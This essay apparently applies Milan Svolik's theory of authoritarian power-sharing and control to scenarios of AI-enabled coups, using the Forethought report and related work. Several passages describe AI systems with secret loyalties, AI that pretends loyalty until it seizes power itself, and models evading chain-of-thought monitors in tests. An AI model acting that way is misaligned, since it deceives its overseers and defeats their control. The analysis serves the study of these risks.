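# Svolik's problems of authoritarian power-sharing and control, applied to AI-enabled coups

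## Svolik's two problems and how they entered the debate on AI

Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) traces much of how dictators gain, keep and lose power to two conflicts, one between the dictator and the population and one between the dictator and the elites who help to govern. The book entered the debate on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2025 through a worry that rulers might come to depend less on other people. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order, but AI systems built to serve one person might never refuse.

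### The dictator's two problems

Svolik's problem of authoritarian control is the conflict between those who rule and the majority excluded from power. Dictators deal with it by repression and by co-optation, which means giving people benefits in exchange for compliance. Hardly any dictator has the resources to do this alone, so dictators take on allies such as party leaders, traditional elites and the generals in charge of repression. The problem of authoritarian power-sharing is that the dictator and these allies can turn on each other.

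Bashar al-Asad, who ruled Syria from 2000 until rebels drove him out in December 2024, faced both problems. He had trained as an eye doctor and had no following of his own. His father, the previous president, spent his last years eliminating possible challengers and assembling a group of old comrades-in-arms, business elites and Baath Party officials who would back his son. Svolik calls such a group the ruling coalition, meaning the people who support a dictator and, jointly with the dictator, hold enough power for the regime to survive. Asad faced the problem of control in March 2011, when protests broke out in the southern city of Dera'a and spread across the country within weeks. He had already frozen electricity prices and raised public salaries, hoping to prevent protests. By late April his forces were firing live rounds at demonstrators.

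Svolik uses the term "allies' rebellion" for an attempt by members of the ruling coalition to remove the dictator. He modelled it on the right of "baronial rebellion" in Magna Carta. In practice it usually means a coup, although the winners tend to give it a more favourable name. Hafez al-Asad's faction, for example, called its 1970 takeover the Corrective Revolution.

Svolik argues that a dictator and a few dozen allies cannot simply strike a bargain and keep to it because all authoritarian politics takes place under two conditions. No independent authority has the power to enforce agreements among the dictator, the allies and the agents of repression, and violence is always available as the final means of settling their disputes.

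Suppose a dictator promises a general a ministry in return for support. Independent courts could enforce such an agreement if officials obeyed them, but in a dictatorship the judges answer to the dictator. The promise is therefore only as reliable as the general's ability to punish a breach, which ultimately means the ability to remove the dictator by force. The dictator knows this, and so always has a reason to weaken the general first. Ruling councils and parties can make it easier for allies to notice a breach, but on Svolik's account they constrain a dictator only while the allies have force behind them.

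### How dictators fall

If the masses were the main danger to dictators, most dictators who fall should fall to popular uprisings. Svolik checked this against data on all authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by nonconstitutional means. He could unambiguously establish how 303 of these 316 leaders lost power.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share of the 303 |
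|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders (coup d'état) | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The thirteen unclear cases make little difference, since coups would still make up 65 percent of the 316 even if insiders were involved in none of the thirteen. Short-lived leaders, who may be easy to overthrow, do not explain the pattern either. Svolik found that coups still outnumber every other kind of exit when he excludes leaders who lasted less than a year. The 205 include Nikita Khrushchev, whom Leonid Brezhnev replaced in 1964, and Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana, whom a group of officers ousted in 1966.

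The table leaves out the many leaders who died naturally or left through an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession. Svolik excluded them because a nonconstitutional exit is the kind most likely to have happened against the leader's will. The 68 percent is therefore a share of forced exits, not of all exits. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) reported that about two-thirds of all leadership changes in dictatorships over the same years broke official rules or established conventions. If those changes roughly match the nonconstitutional exits in the table, insiders would have forced out about 45 percent of all the dictators who left office (68 percent of two-thirds).

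The count also covers leaders rather than regimes, and a coup often replaces the leader but keeps the same regime. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) found that only about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War led to a change of regime.

The masses can still threaten a dictator. The table gives each leader a single cause of exit, but real downfalls often have several. Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who had himself come to power by ousting his predecessor in 1987, fled in January 2011 after weeks of protest. Geddes and colleagues recount that military and civilian elites who had supported him then cooperated to move the country towards democracy. His fall could be attributed to either the crowd or the elites, but without the crowd, the elites would probably have kept supporting him. Svolik himself observes that in the classic studies of democratization,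 mass pressure often prompts moderates inside the regime to break with the hardliners.

There is also a selection problem. A dictator who fears a popular uprising, and so spends on police and cheap bread, may never face one. That ruler adds nothing to the uprising row, even though the threat from below has shaped the whole regime. That threat may also have increased the threat from inside, because soldiers strong enough to crush a revolt are strong enough to make demands of the ruler.

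The pattern has changed since the period that dominates Svolik's data. SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*, an article from around 2014, put coups at as much as half of all ousters of autocrats in the 1960s and 1970s but under 10 percent in the most recent decade, when revolts were more common. These percentages must cover a broader set of exits than Svolik's, because they leave so many to be explained by other causes, so they are not directly comparable with his 68 percent. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, likewise argued that the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia, was no anomaly.

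Whether revolts bring democracy is a separate question, and the answer seems to depend on the period. *Only a Moment in Time* (Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues, 2026) finds that the effectiveness of mass mobilization in prompting democratic transitions varied markedly between 1900 and 2019. So the finding that insiders were more likely than popular revolts to overthrow dictators in the second half of the twentieth century is solid, but it is a much less reliable forecast of where the danger to a ruler will lie in the 2030s.

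### Contested and established autocracy

Svolik divides dictatorships by whether the dictator's allies can still credibly threaten to remove him. In a contested autocracy they can, and the threat partly restrains the dictator's ambitions. In an established autocracy the dictator has gained so much power that the threat is no longer credible. Svolik had already drawn this distinction three years before the book, in the article *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009), to help explain why some dictators last so much longer than others.

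A dictator gets from one to the other through a series of small usurpations. Suppose an ally holds a position worth 10 (the numbers here are invented, not Svolik's), and the dictator takes a slice of it, leaving 9. The ally could join a rebellion, which would restore the full 10 if it succeeded, but the ally would lose everything if it failed. With an 80 percent chance of success, rebelling is worth 8 on average, so the ally accepts the loss. But the dictator is now stronger. The next slice leaves the ally with 8, and the chance of a successful rebellion has dropped to 70 percent, so rebelling is worth only 7 and the ally gives in again. Each concession is sensible on its own, but by the end the ally has very little left and no real means of recovering what was taken.

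A personal dictatorship can emerge this way even though none of the allies wants one, but it seldom does. Svolik calls this path possible but unlikely, because the dictator has to survive several power grabs. Allies disagree about the odds, some are bolder than others, and any one grab may set off a rebellion. A dictator with an 80 percent chance of surviving each attempt would survive five in a row only about one time in three.

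Joseph Stalin began as the "first among equals" in the Soviet leadership, when his colleagues could in principle still have removed him. After the purges of the 1930s, he held, in the words of a historian whom Svolik quotes, "limitless power over the fate of every Soviet official." Mao Zedong's position changed in a similar way around 1958. Machiavelli had already distinguished these two kinds of ruler. He contrasted the King of France, who could not take away his barons' privileges without endangering himself, with the Turkish sultan, whose ministers were his slaves.

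Established autocrats eventually lose power, but seldom to their own circle. Svolik's examples are Saddam Hussein, who fell to a foreign occupier; Muammar Qaddafi, who fell to a popular uprising; and Stalin, who died of a stroke. Removal by insiders, the most common exit in the table, had almost disappeared as a danger for these men.

### The Forethought report and its two footnotes

In April 2025 the research organisation Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, in which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could enable one person or a very small group to seize power over a state illegitimately, even in an established democracy. They call this an AI-enabled coup. The systems they have in mind surpass the best human experts at the skills that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They state that the AI of early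 2025 fell far short of that.

They name three risk factors. With singular loyalty, an AI system openly obeys one person or a small group above law and institution, as when a head of state insists that military robots put presidential orders first. With secret loyalty, a system appears to serve the institution that uses it but works for someone else, most plausibly an executive of the company that built it. With exclusive access, a few people have far more capable AI than everyone else, and can use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons in ways no one else can match.

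Davidson and colleagues base their argument about singular loyalty on the point that people in power depend on others. They open it with the statement that "even dictators rely on others to maintain their power," for which footnote 21 cites Svolik's 2012 book without comment. Footnote 26 cites the book again, in support of the claim that people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. That note lists four kinds of example: officials who refuse instructions, corporate whistleblowers, soldiers who will not join a coup, and autocrats who must win the support of key groups like the military to carry out their policies. It cites Svolik for the last of these. Neither footnote gives a chapter or page.

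Both citations are fair, since Svolik does hold that dictators can rarely rule alone. But the dependence he describes is narrower than the one Davidson and colleagues discuss, which includes everyone whose labour keeps a state running, such as private soldiers, clerks and factory workers. Svolik's ruling coalition consists of people who hold power, and a clerk holds very little. A ruler who replaced every clerk with software might still need the generals, and a ruler who no longer needed the generals might still face a restive population. The two kinds of dependence can exist separately, and a bare citation of the book does not distinguish them.

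Davidson and colleagues touch on both of Svolik's problems without using his terms. They warn that AI workers could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective, which bears on authoritarian control. They also warn that a coup leader could later replace even "their closest allies" with loyal AI systems, which bears on power-sharing. But they do not examine what would happen to the ruling coalition's threat of rebellion, or whether a contested autocracy would become an established one. Any fuller application of Svolik to AI-enabled coups is therefore a reconstruction that combines his theory with their scenarios and reaches conclusions that neither he nor they drew.

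The literature review in *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on how the design of AI systems can enable authoritarianism, describes a school of thought in which institutions are tools for managing the tension between appeasing ruling elites and repressing citizens. This view is close to Svolik's, but it emphasizes what institutions do for a regime more than how its leader might fall.

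### Two meanings of "coup"

Svolik's book and the Forethought report use the word "coup" differently. For Svolik, a coup d'état is the forced removal of an authoritarian leader by any regime insider, whether or not the military takes part. For Davidson and colleagues, it is a seizure of power by someone who may be a head of state, a military officer or the head of an AI company, and the government that loses power may well be a democracy.

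The two usages are nearly opposite when applied to a sitting head of state. Davidson and colleagues call it an executive coup when such a leader removes the checks on the office. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Davidson agreed that this is the same as a "self-coup", or autogolpe. He called it a much fuzzier concept, because a country can slide into authoritarian rule over years and nobody can say quite when the coup took place. Under Svolik's definition none of this is a coup, since the leader stays in office. If the leader is already a dictator and the checks are the dictator's own allies, removing them is closer to the usurpation that the threat of a coup is supposed to deter.

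Such definitions change the numbers considerably. *AI-Enabled Coups* reports over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, close to Svolik's 205, but it counts seizures of power by military or other elites, while he counts fallen dictators. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, which treats coups and "autocoups" within one framework, reports 245 removals by coup from 1950 to 2024 in one dataset. In another, coups account for more than half of about 145 irregular exits from 1945 to 2015.

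So the 205 coups in Svolik's table cannot serve as a base rate for the events that Davidson and colleagues fear. An officer who used military AI to topple a dictator would fit both definitions. Svolik's count would not include a president who used it to dissolve the legislature, because the president would not have lost office. If the head of an AI company overthrew a dictator through secretly loyal systems, that might not count as a coup in the table either, unless that person was already a regime insider.

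## Power-sharing with elites when AI can replace them

Svolik's account of when a dictator's allies rebel, and why they often wait too long, may still hold for a ruler with loyal AI, although his count of fallen dictators can't be used to estimate the odds of an AI-enabled coup. He first set out the account as a formal model in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, and returned to it in *And Then There Was One!*, the chapter on the path to personal dictatorship in his 2012 book.

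### How the model works

In the model, a dictator and a group of allies play a repeated game. In each round the dictator either respects the current division of power or takes part of the allies' share. The allies see only signs of this choice, such as a sacked minister or a new guard regiment, and any of these might have an innocent explanation. They then decide whether to rebel, and each power grab they let pass leaves them weaker.

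Gehlbach and colleagues, including Svolik, attribute the drift towards personal rule in this model to imperfect information and commitment problems, which are both necessary. If allies could see every power grab, they could respond to each one, and a dictator who knew this would have little reason to try one while they were still strong. If the dictator could make a binding promise to take no more power, the allies would not need to watch for grabs. Because neither is possible, allies have to act on suspicion. If they rebel at every bad sign, they will sometimes risk their lives against a dictator who has taken nothing, but waiting for proof will let some real grabs go unopposed.

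Elites also have to act together to remove a dictator. As Cheung (2024) explains in *Trajectories of Authoritarian Consolidation*, a dissertation on how dictators accumulate power, a rebellion needs enough participants to succeed, so anyone who doubts that others will join has a reason to stay out. Vyacheslav Molotov, Lazar Kaganovich and Georgi Malenkov misjudged their support when they tried to oust Khrushchev in 1957. They lost their political careers, and Khrushchev stayed in power until another group removed him in 1964.

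In Svolik's model, a dictator either keeps to the power-sharing deal or reneges and takes a fixed amount of power. This simplification matters a good deal for AI. Svolik acknowledged that a real dictator would choose how much to take, and suggested thinking of the fixed amount as the most he can take without his allies perfectly observing it. Cheung focuses on that choice and ranks a dictator's moves by how much they disrupt the balance of power. Moving people between posts is the least overt, restructuring institutions comes next, and taking powers directly is the most overt.

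Le Kha Phieu, the general secretary of the Vietnamese Communist Party, openly tried to change the party's statutes so that he could also be president, and the old guard removed him in 2001. Anwar Sadat was more patient. Powerful figures in Egypt's ruling party had accepted him as president in 1970 because he looked easy to manipulate, and one of his early appointments was a mild-mannered bureaucrat who would alarm nobody. Over six years he weakened and finally dismantled the institutions meant to restrain him. In Cheung's data on 363 leaders in 128 countries, the moves a leader has already made help to predict the next one, which suggests that sequences matter more generally. It does not prove that the leaders planned the whole sequence from the start.

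AI could let a ruler take more power from allies without their noticing. If a president dismisses forty colonels, the allies can easily recognize a move against the army. Buying autonomous drones that can operate without colonels is more ambiguous, because the president may only be keeping up with a rival country, and Davidson and colleagues expect competition to push militaries towards automation in any case. The allies would know about the drones, but they could not easily tell whose orders the drones would follow in a crisis.

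### From loyal AI to established autocracy

Restated in Svolik's terms, the argument that AI could free a ruler from the ruling coalition has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A ruler needs allies because they supply the force and the administration that keep the regime alive.
2. Advanced AI can supply both.
3. A ruler can make that AI loyal to one person.
4. The allies therefore lose their credible threat to remove the ruler, and established autocracy becomes easier to reach.

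A central idea in recent research on power-sharing, according to a review by Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), is that rulers must share power to keep the support of people beyond their inner circle. But sharing power also strengthens the people who receive it, which Paine calls the threat-enhancing effect. An ally who commands a garrison, for example, has more to lose from a failed coup but is also better able to launch one. A ruler who could get the same services from machines would therefore have a strong reason to do so.

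The claim that AI can supply force and administration is about future systems. Davidson and colleagues calculate that by 2030 AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if it used computing power as efficiently as the human brain. They also cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate and could cost less than $1 an hour once factories mass-produce them.

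A ruler would need more than cheap labour to replace a general, because a general matters less for his own work than for the thousands of people who obey him. But machines that replaced his soldiers and took orders from someone else would remove his power, even if they could not match his judgement.

Whether automating the military protects a ruler or endangers him depends on whom the AI systems obey. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists loyal automated militaries and bureaucracies among the ways AI could concentrate power, but also warns that AI-controlled militaries could make coups more likely. If military drones obey the president directly, a general no longer has an army to use against him. But if they obey whoever holds the general's command codes, the general can attempt a coup without persuading any colonels to join, and the president is in more danger than before.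 *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) focuses mainly on the case that favours the ruler, in which automation makes security forces less able to overthrow a government or refuse its orders.

So the conclusion depends heavily on the premise about loyalty. Suppose, for the moment, that it holds.

### When the allies would fight back

Allies facing possible replacement might rebel if they expect to do better than under the status quo. Suppose, as an illustration and not Svolik's own equation, that a successful rebellion is worth 10 to the allies, a failed one is worth −30, and the status quo is worth 0. If *p* is the chance of success, rebelling is worth 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 30 on average, which is better than the status quo only if *p* exceeds 0.75.

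Now suppose the allies expect the ruler to replace them with AI, and value that outcome at −14. Rebelling then only has to be better than −14 instead of 0, which it is whenever *p* exceeds 0.4.

| Chance of success | Average value of rebelling | Allies who expect to keep their place (0) | Allies who expect replacement (−14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | Rebel | Rebel |
| 0.5 | −10 | Do not rebel | Rebel |
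| 0.3 | −18 | Do not rebel | Do not rebel |

When a rebellion has a 0.5 chance of success, allies who feel secure do not rebel, but allies who foresee being replaced do. Once loyal AI forces have cut that chance to 0.3, the allies do not rebel even if they know they will be replaced. The most dangerous time for the ruler may therefore be the transition, after the allies have understood the plan and before the AI forces are in place. Koga (2013) found a similar pattern for purges without AI in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*. Eliminating strong rivals is risky at first, because it may provoke an immediate coup, but it benefits the ruler later because the remaining elites are less able to punish the ruler.

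A ruler who understands this has good reason to act gradually or secretly. Allies are unlikely to be certain about their future, so let *q* be the probability they assign to being replaced. Doing nothing is then worth −14*q* to them, and with an even chance of success they rebel only if *q* is above about 0.71. They could therefore think replacement more likely than not and still not rebel. Davidson and colleagues also raise the possibility that a ruler with better AI than everyone else might get good advice on which systems to deploy and when.

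The ruler could try to buy the allies off instead. If a generous pension made replacement worth −4 to them rather than −14, the chance of success above which they would rebel would rise from 0.4 to 0.65, and allies with an even chance would accept replacement. But they would have to believe that the ruler would keep paying after they had lost the means to punish a ruler who stopped, and no court in a dictatorship can enforce such a promise.

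A ruling council with the right to inspect the ruler's AI systems could warn the ruler's allies in time. But Boix and Svolik (2009) argue in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* that such institutions work only while the allies can credibly threaten to rebel.

The calculation also treats the allies as a single actor, which probably makes them look more united than they would be. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and his coauthors in which any group within a coalition can throw out the other members if it has more combined power than they do. If three members have power 3, 4 and 5, no two of them will join to throw out the third, because the stronger of the two would then throw out the weaker.

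Now suppose AI adds to the strongest member's power, a step not in the original example. When that member reaches 6, the other two still have 7 between them and could throw the leader out. But the member with 3 will not help, because the member with 4 would then no longer need a partner and could throw out the member with 3. Once the leader reaches 8, the leader can throw out both. A member who expects to lose either way might still take the chance that a colleague would spare them, but fear of replacement need not unite the allies, even while they have enough power to stop the leader.

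### Whether the AI would be loyal

Davidson and colleagues expect pressure for AI systems to follow the law and ethical norms as well as obey leaders, and they do not expect slavish loyalty by default. But they worry that a determined leader could overcome this pressure. A dictator would meet less of it, but there would still be the technical question of whether anyone can train a system to obey one person reliably and then check that the training has worked.

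OpenAI's safety overview of its model GPT-6 Astra is relevant to the checking. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works on a task. It found that models of Astra's class could evade this monitoring under adversarial conditions, largely in tests that instructed the model to evade it.

OpenAI saw no evidence that the models were hiding their reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and it thought the risk might be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. Astra was also less likely overall than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions.

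This suggests that a ruler could not rely on reading an AI system's reasoning to find out whether it was loyal. It is only weak evidence that an AI would defy a ruler, because a model that evades a monitor when told to is still following orders.

Even a modest loss of reliability in the AI forces could change whether the allies rebel. In the worked example, allies who expected to be replaced would again choose to rebel if unreliable AI forces raised their chance of success from 0.3 to 0.45.

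*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) takes the doubt about loyalty much further. It argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because even the harshest regime cannot threaten or compel autonomous software into compliance. A ruler indeed cannot threaten software, but an owner who still controls it can retrain it, copy it or switch it off, which is not possible with a general. The argument is therefore persuasive only for AI that has escaped its owner's control. Davidson and colleagues allow for something like this, suggesting that a coup might succeed for a while with AI that only pretends to be loyal, until the systems seize power for themselves.

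An AI system might also be perfectly obedient to someone other than the ruler. Davidson and colleagues think that secret loyalties could be very hard to detect, especially if the company that builds a system is far ahead of the bodies that inspect it. A ruler who cannot verify whom the AI serves faces the power-sharing problem again, but now as the less informed side. The ruler cannot be sure how much control the builder has kept, just as the allies in Svolik's model cannot be sure what the dictator has taken from them.

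However, a hidden threat restrains a ruler less than an open one. The possibility that allies will rebel can make a dictator cautious because the dictator knows about it. A secret loyalty that nobody suspects could bring down a ruler without first making that ruler behave better.

### AI suppliers as new allies

Even AI that serves only the ruler needs people to build it, improve it, supply its chips and electricity, and repair its robots. A ruler who gets rid of the generals may end up depending on these people instead. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which is about AI that companies use internally, describes how this could happen without anyone planning it. Governments could come to rely on highly advanced AI for critical strategic operations, and political power could drift towards the companies or individuals who control it.

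In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, José Kaire (2026) sees a possible early case in China. Kaire studies how dictatorships adapt when their economies open up, and he argues that new sources of wealth let a leader bring in new allies and weaken the old ones. One of Xi Jinping's closest allies heads the commission that oversees science and technology, and the state has promoted AI firms that fit Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent technology entrepreneurs. Kaire suggests that the new elites could become an alternative base of support, which would give Xi more freedom to act against the established ones. He adds that nobody knows yet how far this goes.

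If Kaire is right, AI matters to authoritarian power-sharing well before it can replace a general. But the new elites he describes owe their success to the leader, so they are more like the sultan's servants in Machiavelli's comparison than the French king's barons. They would belong to the ruling coalition in Svolik's sense only if the regime could not survive without them.

An AI company's bargaining power over a ruler depends on what it can withhold. A company that runs the ruler's AI in its own data centres can switch it off, at least until soldiers seize the facilities, while one that has handed over a finished copy can only refuse to supply the next version. That refusal would be a serious threat to a ruler with well-armed rivals abroad, but a minor one if the ruler's only opponents are unarmed.

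AI suppliers can disagree with their customers about how their technology is used. In 2026, the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic disputed limits on military use of the company's models. In a democracy, a company can take such a dispute to the courts or the press, but a dictator's supplier would have little to rely on except its ability to withhold the technology.

Davidson and colleagues argue that AI developers' staff may not be able to keep a ruler in check, because AI could replace them as well as the ruler's older allies. In one of their scenarios, a leading AI project replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction, however unethical. The chief executive could then have this system build the next generation of AI, perhaps with secret loyalties, without any employee needing to know.

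Automating an AI supplier's staff removes hundreds of people who might refuse an order or leak it, but it leaves whoever controls the company, who no longer needs the staff's cooperation either. The ruler could seize the company, but might need the company's own systems to do it. In Acemoglu's model, a coalition of two is stable only if both members have exactly equal power, since otherwise the stronger one gets rid of the other. A ruler and a single AI supplier would be such a coalition, and it is not obvious which would be stronger.

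## Control of the masses when AI replaces soldiers and workers

A ruler who had reached agreement with the generals and the AI suppliers would still have to govern millions of people who have no share in power. Svolik's 2012 book examines two ways to control them, repression by soldiers (chapter 5) and co-optation through a party (chapter 6). AI could make repression depend less on people, but it might also undermine the party.

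### Why dictators fear their own soldiers

Police and specialised security agencies do most of the everyday repression in dictatorships. Svolik (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*, points out that these forces lack the numbers, equipment and training to suppress an uprising of several tens of thousands of people, which leaves the army as the last resort. But the resources that let soldiers put down a crowd also let them act against the ruler. Svolik calls this a moral hazard, an economics term for the risk of relying on someone who can use the position for their own ends.

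Tunisia's presidents Habib Bourguiba and Ben Ali dealt with the risk by keeping the army small, poorly equipped and out of politics. Soldiers could not join the ruling party. When some of them tried to take part in its 1979 congress, Bourguiba stayed away and dismissed the defence minister. The drawback of this policy became clear when the uprising that began in December 2010 overwhelmed the police. General Rachid Ammar, the army's chief of staff, defied an order to help them, and the army had few privileges to lose by refusing.

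Cuban governments in the 1930s had the opposite problem, because they depended on the army too much to refuse its demands. In 1936 President Miguel Mariano Gómez vetoed a bill that expanded the army's role in rural education. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach Gómez, and Congress did so because it feared a coup. Svolik calls the Tunisian arrangement perfect political control and the Cuban one military tutelage.

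Where the army is useful but not indispensable, it and the government bargain by brinkmanship. Soldiers threaten to intervene, and the government defies them to see whether they mean it. Nawaz Sharif defied the army this way in Pakistan, although he was an elected prime minister. He forced out one army chief in 1998, when he was popular, but he had lost that popularity by 1999, and the army deposed him when he tried to dismiss the next chief.

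Svolik (2013), in *Contracting on Violence*, therefore expects military intervention to be most likely at intermediate levels of mass threat, and his data on many countries support this. When the threat is low, the government has little need of an army and the army lacks the means to intervene, whereas an army the government cannot do without gets what it wants without intervening. Svolik (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships*, reports that the military was directly or indirectly involved in about 30 percent of authoritarian governments between 1946 and 2008. Soldiers helped to remove or install roughly two of every three Latin American leaders in that period, but the Communist dictatorships of Eastern Europe kept firm control of their armies for most of their existence.

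A ruler could try to pay the army to stay loyal. In *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni model an elite that can build a strong military but must then make concessions to keep it obedient or risk it turning on them. But soldiers have as little reason as other allies to trust a ruler's promises, and Gehlbach and colleagues note that the ruler will be tempted to withdraw the concessions once a revolt is over.

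Jack Paine's *The Dictator's Power-Sharing Dilemma* (2020) connects this problem to the one with the elites. A dictator cannot meaningfully share power with well-organised masses without moving to democracy, so the dictator expands the army instead. But a larger army takes in more elite factions, each of which can now attempt a coup. A stronger threat from below can instead make the ruler safer when the elites themselves fear mass rule. Malaysian business elites who feared communism, and white South Africans under apartheid who feared majority rule, had good reason not to weaken the government by fighting over it.

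### How a party binds its members

A ruling party gives its members a stake in the regime through their careers. Members do tedious or unpleasant work when they are young, and those who have served get the good posts later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a member loses 1 a year during ten years of service, then gains 3 a year from a post over the next ten. The whole career is worth 20. After the first ten years, the member has already lost 10, and the 30 still to come depends on the party staying in power. Someone who had received 20 in cash at the start would be just as well off but would have no reason to defend the regime.

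The evidence that parties help dictatorships survive is fairly strong. *Why Authoritarian Parties?* (2012), Svolik's sixth chapter, cites research showing that single-party dictatorships are less likely than other kinds to break down and democratize. Leaders of dictatorships with parties are also less likely to fall to coups and popular uprisings. Some of the causation may run the other way, since a secure regime can more easily build a lasting party.

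AI threatens this bargain because the party needs posts to hand out. If software is going to run the ministries, a 25-year-old has little reason to spend ten years earning a post in one. Members in mid-career would be angrier still, because they would have served their ten years and lost the thirty years of benefits that were supposed to follow. A ruler could preserve the party by keeping the posts and giving them no work, but would lose some of the savings from automation. So the case for automating repression does not carry over to administration, where jobs exist partly to reward party members.

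### Romania in December 1989

Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's Communist ruler, favoured his secret police and sent conscripts to work on harvests and building sites. In mid-December 1989 the eviction of a pastor set off protests in the city of Timișoara, and soldiers fired on the crowds, killing dozens. On 20 December, with the city's factories on strike, the troops pulled back. The next day a rally Ceaușescu had called in Bucharest turned against him, and his forces fired on protesters that night. By midday on 22 December the army had changed sides and Ceaușescu had fled by helicopter. Soldiers shot him on Christmas Day after a brief trial.

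The case counts against the view that human soldiers are a dependable safeguard, because these soldiers obeyed at first. The firing stopped partly because individual conscripts refused, but also because Victor Stănculescu, the general Ceaușescu had just put in charge of the army, ordered the troops back to barracks.

| What happened in 1989 | With machines that obeyed only Ceaușescu |
|---|---|
| Protests spread in Timișoara | No change, unless surveillance broke them up early |
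| Troops fired on the crowd | Machines would have fired too |
| Factories went on strike | No change, unless machines could also run the factories |
| Troops withdrew from Timișoara | Machines would have stayed |
| The Bucharest rally turned on Ceaușescu | No change |
| Stănculescu sent the army back to barracks | His order would have had no effect |

Autonomous forces would have changed the two steps that decided the outcome, but only if they had answered to Ceaușescu personally. If they had answered to the defence ministry, Stănculescu could have recalled them with one command. The anger and the strikes would have been the same in either case, so Ceaușescu might have held the square in Bucharest and still faced workers across the country who refused to work for him.

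### Refusing to fire, striking and paying taxes

Davidson and colleagues start by observing that military force needs personnel and government action needs civil servants. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar point about security forces, whose members can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Soldiers who come from the population may also be unwilling to harm it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes loyal automated militaries among the developments that could remove such checks.

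A ruler could escape this check long before AI ran the whole economy, because machines would only have to replace soldiers at the decisive place. Suppose it takes 5,000 armed personnel to hold a capital and the army has 20,000 soldiers. At least a quarter of the soldiers must then be willing to fire. If the ruler has 3,000 machines, only 2,000 willing soldiers are needed, a tenth of the army. Dictators already look for a loyal minority to fill such roles. The Asads favoured Alawis, members of their own minority sect, in key security positions, and Saddam Hussein staffed his internal security services overwhelmingly with people from the area he came from. The machines would still need fuel and repair, but mechanics could do that work in guarded depots without having to face the crowd.

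Removing workers' power to strike would take more automation. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the Forethought report, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that labour is a valuable good that nobody can seize, though a government can lock up the person who has it. Hadshar expects AI eventually to do most or all human work, which would leave most people with no labour to withhold.

Strikes could remain effective until quite late in the replacement of workers by machines. A power grid with automated control rooms still needs crews to repair the lines, and the grid may fail within weeks if they walk out. The ruler therefore needs machines for every essential job, or at least enough of them to keep essential services running until the strikers run out of money. Office work would be easier to automate than physical work, since a government with enough computing power can copy software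 quickly but has to build robots one at a time. As the number of indispensable workers shrank, each would have more power to disrupt, but a few hundred engineers are much easier to pay off or guard than half a million factory workers.

The argument about taxes is that governments have a reason to treat people well, even when no revolt is under way, if they depend on them for revenue. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers who needed money and soldiers from their subjects had to bargain with them, and granted rights in return. Governments funded by oil have less need to bargain. If AI produced most of a country's output, and the government could tax or own it, that government would resemble an oil state. It would have less reason to educate its people or keep them healthy, and would lose less revenue from mass arrests.

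Independence from taxpayers requires the most automation, and a government able to collect the proceeds. A dictatorship that rented its AI from abroad might lose its citizens' wages as a tax base while the profits went to another country. Independence from taxpayers also does not make a ruler safe. Qaddafi had plenty of oil, but an uprising with foreign help still drove him out. If citizens lost their leverage as taxpayers, a ruler could neglect them and lose less revenue, but they could still rebel if the ruler had no reliable force to stop them.

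Hadshar told Qureshi that her main worry was groups with superior AI poisoning public opinion against their opponents and striking deals with other powerful actors, more than robot armies. If people never agree on whom to resist, they will not strike or protest, no matter how much leverage they still have.

### Machines that watch and machines that fight

The AI systems that authoritarian governments use today mostly help police find people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* examined six systems in use around the world, relying mainly on sources gathered in July and August 2025. One is Sfera, the facial recognition system in the Moscow metro, which the authorities introduced as a convenient way to pay fares. By 2022, reports had linked it to the detention of 141 people for taking part in protests. Some people who had protested in the past said police arrested them shortly before major holidays,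 before any new protest had taken place.

In Xinjiang, in western China, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines biometric, medical, location and other records on the Uyghur minority. The cameras that feed it use advanced image recognition, but investigators found that fairly simple rules determine whom to detain. So a government can repress people on a large scale with far less advanced AI than the Forethought report describes. But it still needs officers to make the arrests, and they can refuse.

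Human review can be a weak check on an AI system, as with Lavender, which the Israeli military used to recommend targets in Gaza. The military stated that analysts verified each target against its own rules and international law, but investigative reports described analysts who spent about 20 seconds on a target and confirmed only that it was male. A person reviewing recommendations at that speed could in principle reject one, but would have little time to find a reason to.

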